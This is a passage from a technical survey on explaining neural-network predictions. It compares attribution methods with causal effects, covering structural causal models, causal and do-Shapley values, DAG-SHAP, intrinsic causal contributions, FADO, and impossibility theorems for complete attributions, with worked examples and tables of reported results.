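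Limmer, Udluft and Otte (2024), in *Neural-ANOVA*, avoid this by fitting a mixed derivative of the network to the data. The network itself is then the integral they need, and they only have to evaluate it. *The Deep Arbitrary Polynomial Chaos Neural Network* (2023) and *Structured Neural Chaos* (2026) present networks whose learned coefficients give the indices directly. All three methods require a network designed for the purpose, so they don't help explain a conventional network already in use.

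One can fit a simpler model to the network's outputs, as *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) does with polynomials for image classifiers. The formula is then exact for the simpler model, but any mismatch between the two models remains. This mismatch can be systematic. On a test function with 15 inputs, Darges and colleagues found that their basic network overstated interactions when the true function had few, and they had to set many of the hidden weights to zero to correct this.

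### The cost of each method, and what reruns leave out

| Quantity | What it averages over | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Forward difference | Nothing | 2 |
| Individual curve with $g$ points | Nothing | $g$ |
| Average marginal effect | $n$ cases, each from its own value | $2n$ |
| Partial dependence with $g$ points | $n$ cases, all set to the same value | $ng$ |
| Accumulated local effects | Cases near each value, $n$ in all | $2n$ |
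| All first-order and total Sobol' indices | $N$ random pairs of cases | $N(d+2)$ |

The first two rows give exact results. The averages in the next three are exact for the cases used, but are estimates when applied to a wider population. The procedure for Sobol' indices produces only estimates.

None of these numbers measures how the world would respond to a change in an input. Löwe and colleagues give several reasons why an input can go with a higher prediction without causing a higher outcome. The outcome may influence the input, or a third factor may influence both. An input may also act through another input, as income does through savings. In the credit example, the derivative, the forward difference for one unit, the average marginal effect and the slopes of both kinds of curve all equal 2 for income. The total causal effect is 4, and more runs would not bring any of these measures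 closer to it. An analyst who already knows how savings respond to a raise can compute the total effect from two runs by changing income and savings together.

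## Total causal effects when inputs influence one another

To describe how inputs influence one another, researchers usually use a structural causal model, which combines a causal graph with an equation for each variable. They have used these models to compute effects for trained networks and to train new ones, and several attribution methods now build on them.

### Putting a network into a causal graph

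A structural causal model gives every variable $V$ an equation of the form

$$V = f_V\bigl(\mathrm{pa}(V),\; U_V\bigr)$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}(V)$, the "parents" of $V$, are its direct causes in the graph, and $U_V$ stands for everything else that influences it. In the credit example, savings equal half of income plus a personal part $U$. An intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(V = v)$, sets $V$ to $v$ and cuts it off from its causes (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*), leaving the other equations unchanged.

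Finding the effect for one person takes three steps, which Karimi (2026) describes in *Position*. The analyst works out the person's $U$ values from their data (abduction), sets the input to its new value (action), and recalculates everything downstream with the same $U$ values (prediction). So someone who saves an unusually large amount for their income still does so after a raise.

A trained network adds one more equation to the causal model, $\hat Y = f(X_1, \dots, X_n)$, with an arrow from every input to the prediction $\hat Y$. This prediction is a separate variable from the actual outcome $Y$. Bjøru and colleagues point out that the inputs always cause the prediction but rarely cause the outcome. For example, a person's smile affects the pixels in a photograph, and those pixels cause the network to output "smiling". Repainting the mouth in the photograph changes the output but not whether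 the person was smiling.

The same network and data can be consistent with very different total effects. For example, let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ in a population where the two inputs are always equal and average zero. Suppose someone then sets $x_1$ to $z$ for everybody.

| How the inputs are related | Average prediction after setting $x_1$ to $z$ |
|---|---|
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | $z^2$ |
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 0 |
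| A hidden third factor causes both | 0 |

In the first row, $x_2$ follows and also becomes $z$. In the other two rows, $x_2$ keeps its old values, which average zero. Observing more people from this population would not help choose between the rows, because all three graphs produce exactly the same data.

### The average causal effect of an input

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, were among the first to treat a trained network as a structural causal model in order to explain it. They define the average causal effect of setting input $i$ to a value $\alpha$ as

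$$\mathrm{ACE}_i(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat Y \mid \mathrm{do}(x_i = \alpha)\bigr] - \text{baseline}_i$$

The first term is the average prediction after setting input $i$ to $\alpha$ for everyone. The baseline is the average of that term over the input's range, with every value equally likely. If the average prediction is the same for every $\alpha$, the effect is zero at every value. These effects don't have to add up to the prediction minus a reference prediction, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't think they should.

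The motive for averaging over the other inputs was an objection to integrated gradients, which can give the same input value different scores. For $f(a, b) = ab$ and a reference of (2, 2), integrated gradients gives $a$ a score of 3.5 at the point (3, 5) and 51 at (3, 100), although $a$ is 3 both times. Averaging over $b$ gives $a = 3$ a single score, which is reasonable for a summary of the network. But the difference between 3.5 and 51 isn't an error, because raising $a$ from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when $b = 5$ and 100 when $b = 100$.

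To calculate the first term, Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that inputs don't cause one another, though they may still be correlated through a hidden common cause. They defend this for images, where painting over one patch leaves the neighbouring pixels unchanged. Under this assumption, the other inputs keep their usual distribution after the intervention. The first term is then the same as partial dependence, and the average causal effect is a partial dependence curve shifted so that it averages zero over the input's range. This curve leaves out any effect that runs through another input.

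Averaging over the whole dataset for every value of $\alpha$ is slow, so they use an approximation. Let $\mu$ be the average case, except that input $i$ equals $\alpha$. A second-order Taylor expansion replaces the network near $\mu$ by its value, slope and curvature there. Taking the average removes the slope term, because deviations from the mean average zero. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat Y \mid \mathrm{do}(x_i = \alpha)\bigr] \approx f(\mu) + \tfrac12 \operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\nabla^2 f(\mu)\,\Sigma\bigr)$$

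where $\nabla^2 f(\mu)$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, with zeros in the row and column of input $i$. A polynomial fitted to the results at several values of $\alpha$ then supplies the effect at any other value.

The expansion is exact for quadratic functions, but it can fail badly for the piecewise linear functions common in neural networks. Take

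$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

with $x_1$ set to 0.5 and $x_2$ equal to +1 or −1 with equal chance. The prediction is 1.5 half the time and 0 the other half, so the exact mean is 0.75. The average of $x_2$ is 0, so the expansion starts from $f(0.5, 0) = 0.5$. The second derivative at that point is zero and adds nothing, which leaves 0.5. The shape of the curve is wrong too. As $x_1$ rises from −1 towards 0, the exact mean climbs from 0 towards 0.5 while the expansion stays at 0.

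This is a computation error, and averaging the network's actual outputs would remove it. The derivation assumes smooth activation functions, but the paper's first experiment classifies iris flowers with a network of $\max(0, x)$ units. In such a network, any curvature the expansion captures has to come from a smooth output layer.

In another experiment, they trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one entry at a time, on sequences whose class depends only on the first three entries. It reached 98.94 percent accuracy. They then replaced one entry at a time with random noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first entry changed 1,956 predictions, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none. The third entry therefore had no effect on the predictions in this test, even though it helps determine the real class. The causal method gave it a score of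 zero, consistent with that result, while integrated gradients gave it a positive score.

The method also allows for inputs that influence one another in one special case. A recurrent network that predicts an aircraft's path takes each output as part of its next input, so changing an early input changes the later ones. The network creates these links, so they don't have to be guessed. After an intervention, the method reruns each flight in full and uses the means and covariances from the new flights.

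### When a curve shows a causal effect

Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie worked out in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (2021) when a partial dependence curve shows the causal effect of an input on the real outcome. The predictor must be close to the true average outcome for each combination of inputs. The other inputs must not include any consequence of the input in question, and they must block every "back-door path", meaning every path in the graph that connects the input to the outcome and begins with an arrow into the input. A common cause of the two creates such a path, and including that cause among the inputs blocks the path. Under these conditions, the partial dependence formula is the same as Pearl's adjustment formula for causal effects.

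The requirements are weaker for an effect on the prediction. The function $f$ is known, and intervening on one input can change only the inputs that it influences. A partial dependence curve therefore shows the average total effect on the prediction whenever the input that changes doesn't influence any of the others. In the credit example, this condition holds for savings but not for income. The predictor doesn't need to be accurate, and a hidden factor may influence both the input and the outcome.

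Causal dependence plots, which Joshua Loftus, Lucius Bynum and Sakina Hansen proposed in 2023, show an input's total effect when it influences other inputs. The analyst supplies a structural causal model of the inputs. For each value $z$, the analyst sets the input to $z$ in every case, uses the causal model to update the inputs downstream, runs $f$ on the results and averages the outputs. For $f = x_1x_2$ with $x_1$ causing $x_2$, this total curve is the parabola $z^2$, while partial dependence is flat. Related plots show the direct and indirect effects separately. All these plots require the causal model's equations as well as its graph, because an arrow from income to savings doesn't specify how much people save.

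### Training a network to keep the indirect effects

Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, build the causal links between inputs into the network itself. In their motivating example, a network predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. Status influences education and job role, and education influences job role, but a standard network has no links between these inputs, so intervening on status inside it produces only a direct effect. They argue that in a fair predictor, status should not affect predicted income directly but may affect it indirectly through education and job role, so an auditor needs to see the two effects separately.

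Their network has an extra set of links among the inputs, which follow the arrows of a causal graph that the user supplies. A partial graph will do, but the network then captures indirect effects only along the arrows it contains. Each pass through the data has two phases:

1. Keep the links between inputs fixed, and train the rest of the network on the recorded inputs.
2. Replace each input that has causes by the value that the links predict from those causes. Then train everything together, with a penalty for predicted inputs that differ from the recorded ones.

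The loss in the second phase is

$$R = R_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{cases}}\;\sum_{i\,:\,\mathrm{pa}(X_i)\neq\varnothing}\bigl(x_i - f^0_i(\mathrm{pa}(x_i))\bigr)^2$$

where $f^0_i$ is the learned link that produces input $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. To measure an effect after training, they set one input, use the links to update the inputs it influences, and apply the 2019 expansion to the network. The problem with piecewise linear functions comes along with it.

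Reddy and colleagues' direct effect is Pearl's natural direct effect, averaged over cases. For the indirect effect, the input keeps its old value while the inputs it influences take the values they would have after the change. They describe the total effect as the sum of the two, but this is wrong when inputs interact. If $f = x_1x_2$ and $x_2$ copies $x_1$, moving $x_1$ from 0 to 1 raises the prediction from 0 to 1. The direct effect is $f(1, 0) - f(0, 0) = 0$ and the indirect effect is $f(0, 1) - f(0, 0) = 0$, so their sum misses the whole effect.

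They compared the total effects from their method with those from other methods on four datasets. Lower numbers mean a smaller average error.

| Dataset | Links between inputs | 2019 method | Integrated gradients | Causal Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, three inputs | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Protein signals in cells | 0.22 | 0.71 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
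| Lung disease | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

On the lung data, the result varied by ±0.33, so the lead of 0.02 over causal Shapley values is too small to show an improvement. The simulated data give the clearest evidence that adding links between inputs helps. One of the three simulated inputs, $W$, affects the outcome only through the other two, and adding its outgoing links cut the error for $W$ from 0.08 to 0.04. The error for the input without outgoing links stayed at 0.10.

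The results on fuel consumption are harder to interpret. Reddy and colleagues calculated the correct effects with an adjustment formula, which needs a causal graph. Nobody knows the true graph for the cars, so they drew one from domain knowledge and checked each arrow by asking GPT-3.5, a language model. A wrong arrow could distort both the method and the effects they used to judge it. They also assume that no hidden factor influences several variables at once. The method trains a new network, so it can't explain one that a lender already uses.

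### Giving credit to inputs or to arrows

Causal Shapley values, the variant by Heskes and colleagues described earlier, measure the worth of a coalition $S$ by the average prediction after an intervention on its members. A close relative, the do-Shapley value, uses the real outcome instead, as Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, explain:

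$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S)\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{do}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

Sun and colleagues argue that intervening on whole inputs misassigns credit. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$, part of the value of $X_2$ comes from $X_1$, but an intervention on $X_2$ credits all of it to $X_2$. Always adding causes to the coalition before their consequences avoids this. But then a cause never joins a coalition that already contains its consequences, so it gets no credit for their joint contribution.

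DAG-SHAP treats each arrow in the graph as a player. An intervention on the arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$ fixes the value that $X_2$ receives from $X_1$, without changing what the prediction receives from $X_1$ directly. The method averages over all orders in which the arrows into an input come before the arrows out of it. An input's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing arrows.

In their worked example, $X_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus an independent amount $u$ with the same distribution, and the prediction is the larger of $X_1$ and $X_2$. For the case $X_1 = 1$, $X_2 = 2$, they report 3/4 for $X_1$ and 5/4 for $X_2$ with causal Shapley values, and 3/2 and 1/2 with their arrow method. They argue that $X_1$ deserves more because it also acts through $X_2$. However, they set the prediction before any intervention to 0, while using population averages for the other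 coalitions. Using the population average before any intervention, which is 1, gives 1/4 and 3/4 for causal Shapley values, and 1/2 each for the arrow method. An even split makes sense, since $X_1$ and $u$ are both 0.5 above their averages. The arrow method still fixes the problem of inherited credit, but the example doesn't show that $X_1$ should get more than $X_2$.

Sun and colleagues also tested the method on a neural network trained on simulated data with four inputs. For a benchmark, they split each input that influences others into copies with one outgoing arrow each and attributed the prediction to the copies. All methods used 200 sampled orders. They ran each method twice to estimate its sampling error, then subtracted that error from the method's distance to the benchmark.

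| Method | Mean error | After subtracting sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 3.12 |
| SHAP with the marginal rule | 19.80 | 16.81 |
| Causal Shapley values | 58.75 | 56.83 |
| The same, with causes entering first | 78.92 | 75.99 |

More than half of DAG-SHAP's error came from sampling, while most of the other methods' error came from defining the quantity differently from the benchmark. But the benchmark follows the same principles as DAG-SHAP, so a low error means that the method computes what it is supposed to compute, and does not show whether people should want that quantity.

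Sun and colleagues say that an attribution isn't an effect. In their example, a model predicts the risk of a heart attack. On average, each extra unit of body-mass index adds 1 percentage point to the predicted risk, and each lost hour of sleep adds 2. Someone has a body-mass index 5 units higher than a reference person's and sleeps 2 hours less. The average effects add up to 9 points, but the two factors reinforce each other, so the predicted risk is 11 points higher. An attribution might assign 6.5 of these points to weight and 4.5 to sleep. This accounts for all 11 points, but the person can't conclude that losing the extra weight would lower the predicted risk by 6.5 points.

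### What an input adds beyond what it inherits

Intrinsic causal contribution, a measure that Janzing and others developed, also separates what an input adds from what it passes on. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a relay race. Runner A hands over the baton late, B hands it over later still, and C finishes late. B's intrinsic contribution is only the delay B added to the one inherited from A.

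To apply this to a neural predictor, they write each input in terms of the independent parts $U_1, \dots, U_n$ of the causal model. They then measure how much of the variance of the prediction each part accounts for:

$$\mathrm{ICC}_j(I) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\hat Y \mid U_I, U_j]\bigr) - \operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\hat Y \mid U_I]\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y)}$$

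Here $I$ is the set of inputs whose $U$ values the analyst already knows. The result depends on $I$, so Saha and colleagues average over all orders of learning the values, as Shapley values do, or only over orders in which causes come before their consequences. They prove that if the inputs are independent, the average over all orders splits each Sobol' interaction term equally among the inputs involved. The average over causes-first orders can be estimated from ordinary observations if the graph is given and there are no hidden common causes. The average over all orders also requires the equations, which they learn with a generative model called a causal normalizing flow.

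For the credit score, both averages attribute 80 percent to income and 20 percent to savings, yet a one-unit rise in either input raises the score by 4 once savings have responded. Income gets the larger share because it varies more from person to person, so an intrinsic contribution cannot be used to predict the effect of an intervention.

Saha and colleagues tested the measure on simulated data, the fuel consumption data and COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants. They set to zero the inputs that each method ranked as unimportant and recorded how much the prediction changed, where smaller changes were better. On COMPAS, the two versions scored 5.17 and 5.18, against 5.48 for the best competitor. On the simulated data, nearly all methods tied at 1.9. The test measures which inputs the network relies on, so it can't be used to check whether the method correctly separated inherited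 from intrinsic variation.

One of their checks fits poorly with the definition. They count the near-zero credit given to the simulated input $W$ as a success because $W$ affects the outcome only through other inputs. But that is no reason for a low score, since runner A in the relay race affects C's time only through B and is still responsible for the first delay.

### Effects on the real outcome

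The methods above mostly explain predictions. FADO, from Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, estimates how the real outcome would respond to a change in each input. Its target is

$$\tau_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_i = +1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_i = -1)]}{\sigma_Y}$$

where every input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. FADO is itself a neural network, with 14.2 million parameters. Flaxman and colleagues generated artificial datasets from 11 families of structural causal models and trained the network to output the true effects, which they could calculate because they had built the models. Given a new table of data, it estimates the effects of all the inputs at once, without a graph and without any predictor to explain.

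They used five small causal structures to show that an input's importance for prediction can differ from its causal effect. Each number below is an average over 50 versions of the structure. The SHAP values explain a tree-based predictor trained on the same data, with signs and scale adjusted for the comparison.

| Input | True effect | FADO | Linear regression | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause of the outcome | 1.33 | 0.66 | 1.34 | 0.52 |
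| Shares an observed cause with the outcome | 0 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Upstream cause, acting through a second input | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| The second input in that chain | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.58 | 0.60 |
| Consequence of the outcome | 0 | 0.00 | 1.37 | 0.52 |
| Joint consequence of another input and the outcome | 0 | 0.00 | 1.64 | 0.53 |

The upstream cause in the third row affects the outcome, but it adds nothing once a predictor has the second input, so its SHAP value is close to zero. Changing it would still have an effect of 1.08, so it would be a mistake to ignore it because of its low SHAP value. The last two rows show the opposite mistake, which is to treat a predictive input as a cause. A symptom helps to predict a disease, but treating the symptom doesn't cure the disease. Changing the symptom would still change the prediction, so a method can be right about an input's effect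 on the predictor but wrong about its effect on the patient.

Flaxman and colleagues also compared two Shapley methods against true effects on the outcome, giving both the correct causal model. Across five families of simulated data, do-Shapley values had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with the true effects, while causal Shapley values had correlations of 0.52 to 0.77. A gap is expected because causal Shapley values describe the prediction rather than the outcome. FADO, which had no access to the causal model, did better than do-Shapley values on three of the five families and worse on the two with hidden common causes.

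FADO's estimates separate causes from non-causes better than they measure the size of an effect. For the direct cause in the table, its estimate was only half of the true effect. FADO also does worse when the data fit several causal models equally well. On simulated linear data with five inputs, its estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects when the noise wasn't normally distributed and 0.79 when it was. With normal noise, linear data can look the same whichever of two variables is the cause, so FADO can at best average over the possibilities, weighted by how common they were in its training data.

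FADO's failures on real data are more worrying. In one test, Flaxman and colleagues took data from a randomised trial of marketing e-mails and added a column containing the outcome plus noise. FADO gave this column an effect of 1.03, though changing it could not affect the outcome, and gave the e-mail an effect of −0.01, when the trial had found 0.22. In a physical test with coloured lights and sensors, it gave a score of 0.92 to an infrared sensor that had no effect on the outcome, higher than its score for any of the three lights that did. However, its uncertainty estimates flagged the misleading sensors. On 124 randomised trials without added columns, its estimates for the treatment had a correlation of 0.85 with the trial results, compared with 0.96 for CausalPFN, which is designed to estimate the effect of a single treatment.

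### What to do when nobody knows the graph

All of this is of limited use if the graph is unknown, as it usually is. Karimi, who argues that explaining AI is causal inference "in disguise", concedes that treating it this way replaces one hard problem with another. Even unlimited observations often leave several graphs possible, and the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables. A hidden common cause can also look like an arrow between two inputs. FADO's failures illustrate these problems in practice.

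The usual reply is that ignoring the graph also assumes one. Flaxman and colleagues note that marginal SHAP values match the results of interventions only if the graph is "flat", with no arrows between inputs. Anyone who reads a forward difference or a partial dependence curve as a total effect makes the same assumption. Reddy and colleagues mention the counterargument by Janzing and colleagues that the network's own graph is flat, because its inputs don't influence one another inside the calculation. That settles questions about the calculation, but when an applicant asks what a raise would do, using a flat graph means assuming that higher income doesn't lead to more saving, and that assumption needs evidence.

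Karimi goes further and presents two theorems. The first is that the true structural causal model is enough to answer six basic kinds of question about data, models and decisions. The second is that any other model gets at least one of them wrong. The second theorem is less impressive than it sounds, because it assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions, which is almost the conclusion itself. It also doesn't imply that every question needs the whole model. Karimi accepts that correlation-based explanations may be enough for spotting patterns or biases, and that partial causal knowledge is valuable when people intend to act.

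To calculate the total effect of one input on a prediction, the analyst only needs to know how the other inputs respond to it, and can try several plausible responses when the true one is uncertain. If savings rise by somewhere between 0 and 0.5 for each unit of income, a raise of 1 adds between 2 and 4 points to the credit score. Reporting the total effect as 2 assumes that savings do not rise with income at all.

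## What can be proved about attributions and effects

For a function without interactions, an exact attribution equals the effect of one particular change. For most other functions, no set of scores that add up to the prediction can match the effects of changing the inputs. Both results can be proved in a few lines of algebra, and they hold however accurately the attributions are computed.

### Functions without interactions

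Start with a linear function, $f(x) = b + \sum_i \beta_i x_i$, and the marginal version of SHAP. When input $i$ joins a coalition, its term in the expected prediction changes from $\beta_i\,\mathbb{E}[X_i]$ to $\beta_i x_i$, and the other terms stay as they were. The change is the same for every coalition, and the weights in the SHAP formula add up to 1. The result is the shortcut already used for the credit score:

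$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,\bigl(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\bigr)$$

Integrated gradients gives the same result with the reference value $x'_i$ in place of the mean, because the gradient is $\beta_i$ at every point on the line. Raising the input by $\delta$ changes the prediction by $\beta_i\delta$, so the SHAP value has the same sign as this change when the input is above its mean and the opposite sign when it is below. Reading the sign as the direction in which an increase would move the prediction is therefore wrong for every case below the mean, which is half of all cases if the input has a symmetric distribution.

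What the formula does measure is the effect of moving the input from its mean to its actual value. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general version for additive functions, which are sums of separate pieces $f_i(x_i)$ with one input each. For these functions, SHAP and integrated gradients both give

$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)]$$

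where the average runs over the reference. This equals the removal effect of input $i$: the prediction minus what it becomes, on average, when someone resets that input to its reference value and leaves the others alone. So there is one large class of functions, which may be as curved as they like, where an exact attribution is also an exact model-only effect. It is the effect of one change only, though, and on a curved function it need not resemble the effect of any other.

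### How to divide an interaction

Suppose $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, the input is (1, 1) and the reference is (0, 0). Whichever input switches to 1 first adds nothing, and the second adds 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each a SHAP value of ½. Integrated gradients also gives each input ½, because the gradient with respect to either input equals the other input, which averages ½ along the line from the reference. But resetting either input to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each removal effect is 1. The two effects add up to 2, although the prediction is only 1 above the reference output.

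Other functions have the same attributions at the same point but quite different removal effects. Suppose each input records whether a guarantor has signed for a loan.

| Function | Meaning | SHAP and integrated gradients | Removal effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | The lender needs both guarantors | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | Each guarantor adds half the score | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ | One guarantor is enough | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |

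An applicant who sees the scores ½ and ½ can't tell whether losing a guarantor would sink the application or make no difference.

To see what happens with more inputs, write $v(S)$ for the prediction when the inputs in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have reference values. Any such $v$ splits into interaction terms $a(T)$, one for each set of inputs $T$:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} a(T), \qquad a(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,v(R)$$

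The term for a single input is what that input adds on its own. The term for a pair is what the two inputs add jointly, beyond their separate terms, and larger sets follow the same pattern. For $x_1x_2$, the only non-zero term is the pair term, which is 1. When one guarantor is enough, each single term is 1 and the pair term is −1.

Removing input $i$ destroys every term that contains it. The Shapley value treats the same terms differently. A term $a(T)$ appears only when the last member of $T$ joins the coalition, and in a random order each member is equally likely to be the last. Each member therefore gets an equal share:

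$$\underbrace{v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})}_{\text{removal effect}} = \sum_{T \ni i} a(T), \qquad \phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{a(T)}{|T|}$$

Adding up over all inputs shows why the two can't usually agree:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = \sum_{T \neq \varnothing} a(T), \qquad \sum_i \text{removal}_i = \sum_{T \neq \varnothing} |T|\,a(T)$$

The sum of the scores includes each term once, while the sum of the removal effects includes a pair term twice and a triple term three times, because removing any one member removes the term. The two sums are equal only if $\sum (|T| - 1)\,a(T) = 0$, which is true of additive functions and otherwise requires the interactions in this sum to cancel exactly.

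This comparison of totals applies to any complete attribution method, not just the Shapley rule. For $x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 1), integrated gradients divides the interaction unequally, giving ⅔ to $x_1$ and ⅓ to $x_2$, where the Shapley rule gives ½ each. The removal effects are again 1 and 1, and no complete method can match both because its two scores must add up to 1.

Total causal effects can overlap even when the function is linear. In the credit example, the applicant with income −1 and savings −0.5 scores 4 points below average. Raising income to the average raises the score by 4, because savings rise too. Raising savings alone to the average raises the score by 2. The two effects add up to 6 because both include the 2 points that income contributes through savings. The causal Shapley variant in which income always enters first matches the effect of income, but it must give savings no credit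 to keep the total at −4.

### The same division for variances

In 2014 the statistician Art Owen worked out how the Shapley value relates to Sobol' indices. Let the inputs be independent, and let $\sigma_T^2$ be the variance of the piece of the function that involves exactly the inputs in $T$. If the worth of a coalition is the variance it explains, then

$$\frac{\sigma_{\{i\}}^2}{\operatorname{Var}(f)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}\sum_{T \ni i}\frac{\sigma_T^2}{|T|} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}\sum_{T \ni i}\sigma_T^2$$

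Owen showed that an input's Shapley effect is at least its first-order index and at most its total index. Summing Shapley effects over the inputs counts each piece of the variance once, just as summing SHAP values counts each interaction term once.

The inequality depends on variances never being negative. The interaction terms of a single prediction can be negative, so SHAP values have no such guarantee. An example is $f = 2x_1x_2(1 - x_3)$ at (1, 1, 1) with a reference of zeros. Switching on $x_1$ alone doesn't change the output, and neither does removing it at the end, because the output is 0 whenever $x_3 = 1$. But $x_1$ belongs to a pair term of 2 and a triple term of −2, so its SHAP value is 1 − ⅔ = ⅓. An input can therefore have a small SHAP value because large terms cancel, and its value can be non-zero even if removing it has no effect.

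### The impossibility theorems

The gaps so far have come from interactions, but the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues need only curvature in a single input. They concern how the prediction would change if an input changed somewhat from its current value, which is the question people most often want an attribution to answer.

The result requires the attribution method to be complete and "linear", meaning that if the function is a sum of one-input pieces, an input's score depends only on its own piece. Marginal SHAP meets both requirements, and so does integrated gradients under mild smoothness conditions. Some of the reference must also lie outside the range of changes in question, and the class of possible predictors must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Networks built from $\max(0, x)$ units are rich enough at moderate size.

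Under these assumptions, any behaviour near the case is compatible with any attribution whatsoever. A small example shows how the proof works. Let the input be 1, the reference 0, and the range of interest 0.8 to 1.2, and compare

$$r(t) = 1 - 0.25t + 1.25\max(0,\, t - 0.8)$$
$$d(t) = 1 + 0.25t - 1.25\max(0,\, t - 0.8)$$

Both functions equal 1 at $t = 0$ and at $t = 1$, so every complete method gives the only input a score of 0, even though $r$ rises with slope 1 inside the range and $d$ falls with slope −1. A function that is 1 everywhere also gets 0. Bending the part of $r$ below 0.8 so that it reaches −4 at the reference is enough to change its score to 5.

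The general proof does the same with a distribution of reference cases. It fixes the behaviour inside the range and changes the slope of the line outside it until the average prediction over the reference gives the desired score. Other inputs can be added as separate terms, which do not change this score because of linearity.

To express what this means for a reader, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reading of an attribution as a hypothesis test. The reader has two hypotheses about the predictor, such as "rises with this input" and "falls with this input", and chooses between them from the scores. Specificity is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all predictors in the class. The main theorem is

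$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves equality. No rule for reading the scores, however elaborate, can guarantee more than guessing.

The theorem has two practical corollaries. For recourse, meaning advice on how to obtain a better decision, the reader can't reliably tell whether raising or lowering an input would improve the prediction. For spurious inputs, such as a watermark on an X-ray, the reader can't reliably tell whether the predictor responds to the input at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published study of clinical trials in which Shapley values near zero were taken to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. That inference isn't valid in general, because the function $r$ above has a score of exactly zero and a slope of 1.

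In an earlier result of this kind, Hidde Fokkema, Rianne de Heide and Tim van Erven proved that attributions which vary continuously can give wrong recourse near a decision boundary. The newer theorem applies to any case, near a boundary or not.

The theorem doesn't cover the conditional version of SHAP, for which Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result but would need another proof. It also doesn't cover LIME and plain gradients, because they aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for sufficiently small changes, the gradient always shows whether a differentiable predictor responds to an input, while complete and linear methods can still fail. The theorem also may not apply when a reader knows more about the predictor. If the lender has built the network so that the score can never fall as income rises, the reader can rule out $d$ and doesn't have to guess the direction.

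### Asking the predictor instead

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to query the predictor. To find out whether an input matters within a range of length $\delta$, draw $n$ random values from the range, run the predictor on each, and flag the input if any output differs. This never flags an input that has no effect in the range. Suppose the input does matter, the prediction moves by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere, and it changes by at most $L$ per unit of input. A bump of height $\varepsilon$ must then be at least $2\varepsilon/L$ wide, which gives

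$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs detect the effect 92 percent of the time. The formula holds when the whole bump lies inside the range. If the prediction only starts to move near the far end, the part of the bump inside the range may be half as wide, in which case it takes 11 runs to detect the effect more than 90 percent of the time.

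Two runs are enough to measure the effect of one definite change to one input, but the number needed rises steeply when several inputs may change together. For ten pixels under a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90 percent requires roughly 20,000 runs. They acknowledge that their brute-force method may waste many runs on predictors with a simple structure.

### Five choices behind an attribution

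Sarpong and Commey describe the impossibility result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable requirements. This is less precise than the theorem, since SHAP satisfies completeness and linearity, and the theorem is about what a method gives up by having both. But their survey of 105 works, which classifies additive attributions by five choices, helps show where a definition differs from others.

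| Choice | Question | Method that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for an input to be absent? | SHAP |
| Reference | Compared with what? | Integrated gradients |
| Path | By what route do the inputs get from the reference to the case? | Integrated gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered copies count as nearby? | LIME |
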